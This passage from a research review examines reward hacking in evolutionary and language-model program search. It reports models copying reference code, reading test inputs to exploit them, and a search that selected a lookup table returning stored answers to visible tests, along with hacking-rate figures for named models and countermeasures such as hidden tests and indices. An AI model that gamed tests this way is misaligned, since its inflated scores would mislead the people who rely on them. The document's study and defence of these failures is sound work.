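Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, write that such behaviour typically emerges when a task exceeds a model's ability, a claim they take from earlier work on AI safety. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Evolutionary searches such as Qu and colleagues' leave the model unchanged and select among the programs it writes. Both methods have the problem that only high-scoring attempts influence what comes next.

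A correct kernel in their experiment scored 0.3 plus its speedup, and an incorrect one scored nothing. A small model that they tried first often copied the PyTorch reference instead of writing a kernel. Such a copy runs about as fast as PyTorch, so without a check against copying it would earn about 1.3. In the simplest version of the training, the model made 16 attempts at a task, and the training strengthened each one according to

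advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If one of 16 attempts copies the reference and the rest fail, the copy's advantage is √15, or about 3.9. If eight of the 16 succeed with equal scores and the rest fail, each success has an advantage of 1. A shortcut that is the only success therefore gets almost four times as much reinforcement as it would alongside seven legitimate kernels with the same score. Copying becomes more common even though the copy is no faster than PyTorch.

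Switching to a more capable model reduced the problem but did not end it. On tasks that combined several operations, the stronger model rewrote the easy ones and left the computationally intensive ones to PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues responded by giving no score to any kernel that used PyTorch's own operations.

GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel is harder to reconcile with the claim. ReLU is one of the simplest operations in the benchmark, and the model could certainly write a correct version. But PyTorch's version probably runs almost as fast as the memory allows, so a large speedup may have been impossible without cheating. The claim can still hold if the task was to beat PyTorch and not just to compute ReLU. In that case, a more capable model removes the pressure to cheat only on tasks that leave room for improvement. If the fitness function always rewards a further speedup, the search will eventually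 reach a point where no model can improve its score without cheating.

### A proposer that can read the test

GenProg found by chance a shortcut that deleted the answer files, and it would have been much less likely to find one that needed several coordinated changes. Suppose a shortcut needs three particular edits, each of which appears in one candidate in a thousand, and none helps without the others. Random mutation would produce all three together about once in a billion candidates. A language model given the evaluation code could write them in a single proposal. Many shortcuts that were once too unlikely to matter are therefore now feasible, and a search that uses such a model may find them in its first few attempts.

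A model may not need to see the evaluation code to exploit a test. The standard KernelBench prompt includes the reference program and shows how the test inputs are made. Zhang and colleagues had two language models inspect the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after both corrections. Both models flagged the same six kernels as suspicious, and a manual review found that four of them exploited the test. When the researchers removed the test inputs from the prompt and had the kernels rewritten, the four shortcuts no longer worked. Four is a small number, though there may have been more among the kernels that only one model suspected. The result still suggests that a proposer's knowledge of the test matters, which could not have been true of GenProg's random edits.

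Feedback can reveal information that the prompt omits. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model told which hidden test it failed could adjust its program to pass that test without fixing the underlying fault. This failure is closer to the adversarial kind in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, although one cannot tell from the code alone whether a model meant to deceive anyone. Scaling Intelligence Lab reports that new exploits keep appearing after researchers patch the known ones, and are often harder to detect. It recommends that people read any program with a very high score.

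The ability to read also has an advantage, because an agent can follow an instruction to fix a program that breaks a rule. With random mutation, an experimenter can only delete such programs. Partway through their search, Qu and colleagues banned kernels that ran brief timing tests on themselves to decide which method to use. An agent then rewrote one of the best kernels to comply. The change reduced its speed by 6 percent, but later versions soon recovered the loss.

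Shortcuts can also spread in a way that was impossible in earlier experiments. In GenProg or Avida, a shortcut passed from parent to offspring. The AI CUDA Engineer stores successful kernels and shows them to its language models as examples for related tasks. If the evaluator wrongly accepts a kernel that uses a shortcut, a model can copy the shortcut into a program for a different operation, even if none of that program's ancestors had it.

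## Finding out what was selected, and narrowing the gap

A shortcut copied from another program does not appear in a program's ancestry, so an experimenter may have to find it by testing the program itself. If agents inherit everything from their parents, the experimenter can also search their ancestors for the change that raised the score.

### Diagnosing a maze solver

Suppose an evolved agent crosses its training maze in 45 steps, while its earliest ancestor took 90. The agent may be planning a route from what it has seen of the layout. It may have inherited the correct turns for this one maze. Or it may choose turns as badly as its ancestor did but move twice as far per step, since agents in this population can also evolve to cover more ground per step.

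A held-out test narrows this down. The experimenter runs the agent and its ancestor through fifty unfamiliar mazes, counting wrong turnings as well as steps. Fewer wrong turnings would fit planning but would not prove it, because an inherited rule such as keeping one hand on the wall also works in unfamiliar mazes. The experimenter therefore changes one feature of the task at a time:

| Change | If it plans | If it inherited the route | If it only moves fast |
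|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar mazes | Few wrong turnings | No better than its ancestor | Quick, but with as many wrong turnings as its ancestor |
| Training maze, speed capped at the ancestor's | Still about 45 steps | Still about 45 steps | About 90 steps |
| Training maze, wall sensors off | Gets lost | Still about 45 steps | Gets lost |
| Shorter of two routes closed, with the barrier visible from the fork | Takes the longer route at once | Follows its usual turns | Ignores the barrier until it gets there |

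The last change also separates planning from wall-following, since a wall-follower's route depends only on its rule. Swapping the two routes between trials rules out a preference for one side. Speed may also explain only part of the improvement. If capping the speed raises the time from 45 steps to 60, speed accounts for roughly a third of the improvement.

Turning off the sensors is an example of removing a part to see what depends on it. It needs a control, because an agent that can no longer move at all will fail too. The experimenter can check that the damaged agent still walks down a straight corridor, and can remove other parts of the same size for comparison. If removing a part changes nothing, that part may be useless, or another part may do the same job.

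The same method works on the search itself. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a program search that differed only in whether the language model could run its own experiments between official evaluations. The version with experiments produced better programs for two scheduling and packing tasks, measured on both the hidden cases that guided the search and new cases.

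If the experimenter has saved every ancestor, the record may show that completion time fell from 80 steps to 55 in one generation. The experimenter can find out what that generation's mutation does by adding it alone to the parent and by reversing it alone in the final agent. If the time changes but the number of wrong turns does not, the mutation affected speed. If reversing it makes no difference to the final agent, later mutations may now have the same effect.

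Testing a solution is a better guide than reading it. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a solution written by the coding agent Codex that seemed as if it would not transfer to new data, but its core algorithm transferred best.

A short run can also fail to show what selection favours. Olson, in *Evolution isn't over until you click stop*, describes simulated prey that showed no sign of swarming after 1,200 generations of random attacks, which led him to conclude that such attacks did not select for swarming. But the difference in swarming became statistically significant by generation 2,000 and visible to the eye by about 20,000. If selection for a shortcut is equally weak, a population could pass a held-out check early in a run and the shortcut could still spread later.

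### Which edits raise a program's score

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) traced changes in this way across 121 runs of four evolutionary systems on 16 mathematical and programming tasks. A language model labelled each edit in their dataset, EvoTrace, with one or more of nine types.

The most common type was tuning, which changes numbers in a program but not its method. Other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 1.55 times as high for edits that replaced a core algorithm, 1.61 times for edits that did the same work more efficiently, and 3.58 times for edits that added or removed an outside library. The last figure is the least secure because it rests on 104 edits and on the one label where the model and a human checker did not agree well. Edits that bring in a library also often rewrite the algorithm.

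Pelleriti and colleagues then took 36 programs from the middle of runs, kept their structure fixed and let a standard optimiser adjust their numbers, with 24 evaluations each. This improved 22 of them. They could compare 15 of the tuned programs with the best program of the whole run, and 13 equalled or beat it. So on these mathematical tasks, later generations often achieved no more than tuning an earlier program would have. Such gains are useful if the aim is a better packing of circles, but they are poor evidence that the search was still inventing methods.

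The researchers also reran the prompts behind 36 record-setting programs, ten times each. The new programs almost never matched the original's text, but their median score was 76 percent of the original's. The paper concludes that the gains are broadly reproducible, though this depends on the parent program's score. If the parent had already reached 90 percent of the original's score, a replay at 76 percent would have reproduced none of the gain.

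To find out how often gains came from fitting the evaluator, the researchers rescored programs that the four systems had evolved for problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site, using the site's private tests. Of 30 combinations of system and problem, nine improved on both the public and private tests, nine improved on the public tests but got worse on the private ones, and 12 did not change on the private tests. Some of the private losses were tiny, and only three exceeded 200 rating points. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 points on the private tests while another lost 1,610, although both had improved on the public tests. The researchers write that two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30 percent of their problems, but the counts in their paper show that three did.

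### Hacking rate and hacking gap

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reprints an earlier paper by the same group that turns this comparison into two scores. The public score guides the search, and the private score comes from a more realistic use of the same program.

hacking rate = share of optimisations that improve the public score but not the private one

hacking gap = relative gain in public − relative gain in private

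For example, a kernel that runs 80 percent faster alone but slows a full training run by 5 percent counts towards the rate and has a gap of 0.85. A kernel that runs three times as fast alone and speeds up training by 2 percent has a larger gap, 1.98, but does not count towards the rate.

The researchers tested three language models on 43 KernelBench tasks and ten problems from ALE-Bench, a set of AtCoder contest problems. For kernels, the public score was speed in isolation and the private score was the speed of training a whole model. For the contest problems, the private score used the full hidden set of cases. The results without any countermeasure were:

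| Model | KernelBench rate | KernelBench gap | ALE-Bench rate | ALE-Bench gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 0.77 | 43.3% | 2.24 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 0.96 | 55.7% | 1.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 0.70 | 33.3% | 0.83 |

On KernelBench, GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate and the largest gap, so neither measure can replace the other. The average rates were 78.5 percent on KernelBench and 44.1 percent on ALE-Bench. The paper's headline figures of 73.8 and 46.8 percent also include runs in which the model reviewed its own history for signs of hacking. These reviews had no consistent effect. When the model did one after every new record, the rate fell to 59.1 percent on KernelBench but rose to 64.8 percent on ALE-Bench.

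The paper also reports a figure for KernelBench that rises from 26.4 percent after 10 steps to 57.8 percent after 100. The abstract describes this figure as the percentage of reward hacking, while the results section describes it as the gap between success rates on public and private tasks. These are not the same quantity, because the gap also shrinks when a program improves only on private tasks.

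The kernel rates probably overestimate cheating. If an operation takes 2 percent of training time, a kernel that runs it twice as fast cuts training time by only about 1 percent, which timing noise could hide. The optimisation would then count as hacking even though the kernel works as it should.

In the main part of *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues define the gap as the share of visible tests a program passes minus the share of hidden ones. The hidden tests combine features that the visible tests check separately. In one search for a C compiler, an early candidate passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search later selected a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

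A compiler that passes no tests has a gap of zero, so a small gap is not always a good sign. A large gap can just mean that combining features is hard. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that the gap depends on the units of the two scores, and recommends reporting both scores separately.

Selection on a score does not always widen the gap. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) measured the rate of hacking on kernel tasks that were not used to select its agents, and found that it fell along the lineage. The experiment could not show which changes caused the drop.

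### Hidden tests that change

Hiding the test cases prevents a proposer from writing answers to them, and changing them removes the reward for answers that evolve by chance. Suppose an inherited route shortens an agent's path by 45 steps in one maze but adds 20 steps in any other. If the experimenter uses ten mazes equally often, including that one, the route adds 13.5 steps on average, and selection removes it.

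*Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) compared three program-search systems on a signal-processing task, with and without access to the evaluator's code and test cases. Access raised the average score by 0.093 on the original cases but by only 0.009 on new kinds of signal and noise. One system gained 0.066 on the new cases, while the other two lost 0.020 each. Systems can also learn the task and the scoring rule from the code, so hiding all of it can withhold legitimate help. An experimenter can avoid this by publishing the rule and hiding only the cases.

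Changing the cases makes generations harder to compare, since a population may seem to get worse when the mazes have just become harder. Running the same unchanged agent on every new set provides a reference. Larger sets also leave less time for the search. In *AdaEva* (2026), searches that tested every candidate on every available case completed the fewest generations and improved little on unseen cases. Adjusting the number of cases during the search worked better.

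A very small hidden set takes few resources but provides little evidence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a gain of 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones, and treats the agreement as evidence of real improvement, though the hidden gain amounts to only two cases. The researchers put little trust in their sets of four to eight cases, where one case moves the result by 12 to 25 points.

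### How hidden tests wear out

A hidden test becomes part of selection once its results affect which candidates reproduce, what the proposer tries next or which run the experimenter reports. For example, if the experimenter runs twenty searches and reports only the one with the best hidden test score, part of that search's lead will be luck, even if no program had access to the test.

In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a program that classifies types of forest. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes, and the system kept the one that gained most on a fixed set of 2,000 cases. Over 30 runs it accepted about 390 changes, 75 of which brought no improvement on a separate set of 50,000 cases. Sun and colleagues give three causes: the highest score among eight candidates is partly due to luck, 200 rounds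 offer many chances for error, and later proposals adapt to earlier results on the same cases.

Their remedy reveals to the proposer only which change, if any, the system accepted, and requires stronger evidence as the search continues. No false acceptances occurred in their experiment, but the system may reject small, real improvements. By their formula, with an overall error limit of 5 percent and two programs that differ on a tenth of the cases, a change must improve the true success rate by about 2.7 percentage points to be detectable in the first round. By round 100, after five accepted changes, the required improvement is about 6.9 points.

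But most of the false acceptances did little harm. The unprotected method ended with a true improvement of 7.04 points and the protected one with 7.02. The unprotected method's score on the reused cases overstated its improvement by only 0.43 points.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) also found in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that reused tests can remain reliable. On eight datasets, agents that learned only whether each attempt beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. But when the researchers gave agents access to the test data and told them to maximise the score by any means, 38 of 102 recorded results overstated performance by more than 10 percent. How fast a reused test becomes unreliable therefore depends on how much each result reveals and how hard the search exploits it.

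Bertran and colleagues could also distinguish the two kinds of result. They summarised each solution in a very short prompt and had a fresh agent rebuild it without the test data. General methods still worked after the rebuild, but gains that depended on particular test cases disappeared. The check flagged every result that exploited the test cases and correctly cleared 91 percent of the others.

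Information can also leak between runs through shared storage on the computer. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, one agent read another's unfinished solution through a shared version-control database. The study recommends isolating each run and scoring the final programs on data the search never used.

### Selecting on several measures

Breeders who care about several traits often combine their measurements into one score. The Smith-Hazel index, which Harold Fairfield Smith published for plants in 1936 and Lanoy Hazel for livestock in 1943, chooses the weights that give the largest expected gain in the goal. With two measures, x₁ and x₂, the index is b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the weights solve

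b₁ × var(x₁) + b₂ × cov(x₁, x₂) = cov(x₁, goal)

b₁ × cov(x₁, x₂) + b₂ × var(x₂) = cov(x₂, goal)

Here the goal is the heritable skill. Let x₁ be the speed score from the earlier example, made up of skill, an independent shortcut and noise, with variances of 1, 4 and 1. Let x₂ be the score on a short test in unfamiliar mazes, made up of skill and noise, with variances of 1 and 3. The equations become 6b₁ + b₂ = 1 and b₁ + 4b₂ = 1, so b₁ is 0.13 and b₂ is 0.22. The test gets more weight despite its noise because the shortcut contributes so much of the variance in speed scores.

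The table gives the gain in skill per generation when the experimenter keeps the best fifth:

| Selection on | Before the shortcut | Independent shortcut | Shortcut at the skill's expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed alone | 0.99 | 0.57 | −0.40 |
| Maze test alone | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Index with its original weights | 1.06 | 0.70 | −0.13 |
| Index with new weights | 1.06 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

Before the shortcut appears, the index should give speed three times the weight of the test. Keeping those weights after the shortcut spreads removes the benefit of the index and, if there is a trade-off, reduces the agents' skill. With a trade-off, the correct weight for speed is negative, so a correctly weighted index favours slower agents. Using an index therefore requires re-measurement. Even with new weights, the index does not stop the shortcut, which in the independent case still gains about 1.24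 points per generation, compared with 2.29 under selection on speed alone.

Zhao and colleagues got mixed results when they added tests of combined features to the visible set and kept the hidden tests the same. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for an SQL database but rose by 25 points for a C compiler, a rise the researchers attribute to conflicting demands on closely connected code. It hardly changed on several other tasks. More tests help when the search could have built the right program but the existing tests didn't reward it, and may not help when the search cannot build it.

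### Evolving the tests

An experimenter can evolve harder tests instead of writing them by hand. In work published in 1990, the computer scientist Danny Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons, to put 16 numbers in order with as few comparisons as possible. His networks had stopped improving, partly because most test cases had become too easy to reveal differences between the networks.

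Hillis added a second population of small groups of test cases. A network scored well by sorting the cases it was given, and a group of cases scored well when networks failed on it. Once most networks could sort a case, it added little to its group's score, and harder cases replaced it. His best network used 65 comparisons without evolving tests and 61 with them. The best known network used 60.

The two populations can also cycle without lasting improvement. If the tests stop checking for an old weakness, networks can reacquire it, and their scores on current tests will not show the loss. Keeping some old tests reduces this problem. If the tests become too hard for every network, all of them fail and selection cannot favor the better ones. Limiting the tests' difficulty reduces that risk.

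*RAISE* (2026) uses a similar method for programs written by language models. It searches for harder variations of the training cases, within a set distance of the originals, and adds them to the test set. Selecting programs by their worst result was unstable because single unusual cases decided the outcome, so the system selects by their average result. This is more stable, but a program can offset one bad failure with good results elsewhere.

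### Physical limits

Checking for scores that beat a physical limit exposes some false ones without new test cases. For kernels, SOL-ExecBench uses the limits of the hardware. For mazes, the limit is the time needed to walk the shortest path at full speed.

For simulated bodies, energy can set the limit. If a creature weighs 1 kilogram and its muscles can deliver 2 joules per jump, it can raise its centre of mass by at most about 20 centimetres. A creature that rises a metre must be getting energy from somewhere else, as Sims's twitching swimmers did.

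Checking whether a completion time is below the legal minimum is easy once someone has worked out that minimum, which may be difficult for a complicated task. The check also misses any shortcut that leaves the time within the possible range. For example, if the shortest legal route takes 40 steps, an agent that walks through one wall but wastes steps elsewhere can finish in 45.

### Are the remedies proxies too?

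Every remedy here except a complete check of all cases replaces one imperfect measure with another, and selection may favor candidates that score well on the new measure without having the intended ability. For example, a compiler that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision passed a standard suite of more than 900 C programs. On the *SpecBench* compiler task, it passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs that it should have rejected. The standard suite contained only valid programs, an omission that the hidden tests exposed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden tests are also finite and cannot certify a program as correct.

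Adding another imperfect measure can help, even though no finite set of them guarantees the skill. Suppose one candidate in a thousand has a shortcut that satisfies a speed measure, and one in a thousand has a shortcut that satisfies a test of wrong turns. If the two are independent, only one in a million has both. Among 100,000 random candidates, an experimenter would expect about a hundred that cheat each measure, but would have only about a 10 percent chance of getting any that cheat both.

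That calculation fails if the same shortcut satisfies both measures. Passing through walls shortens the time and avoids wrong turns, so the second measure adds no protection against it. Rerunning the winners in a different simulator would add protection. A new measure is worth adding when shortcuts that satisfy the existing measures do not satisfy the new one, even if it is no more accurate than they are.

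If an experimenter selects on the sum of several measures, as an index does, a shortcut that satisfies only one of them still raises the total. The population can then acquire one shortcut first and another later, so the chance of getting both is much higher than one in a million. Requiring a minimum score on every measure prevents this, but it also rejects good candidates that fail one noisy test by chance.

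Some checks test the ability directly instead of through a proxy. Mathematicians have proved that a sorting network that correctly sorts all 65,536 arrangements of sixteen zeros and ones will sort any sixteen numbers. When an imperfect test never affects selection, candidates gain nothing by exploiting its particular flaws, as they would with a proxy used for selection. Such a test may still share a flaw with the measure that guided the search, and the experimenter has to replace it once its results start to influence decisions.

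Where an exact check is impossible, direct measurements of the real outcome can be used to correct the proxies, though they take more resources. In *Janus* (2026), a language model writes programs that predict how well a candidate will do in a resource-intensive evaluation. The system adjusts these predictors to fit real results and drops those that predict badly. A predictor can still be wrong about candidates unlike any the system has measured, so the full evaluations have to continue as the search reaches new kinds of solution.
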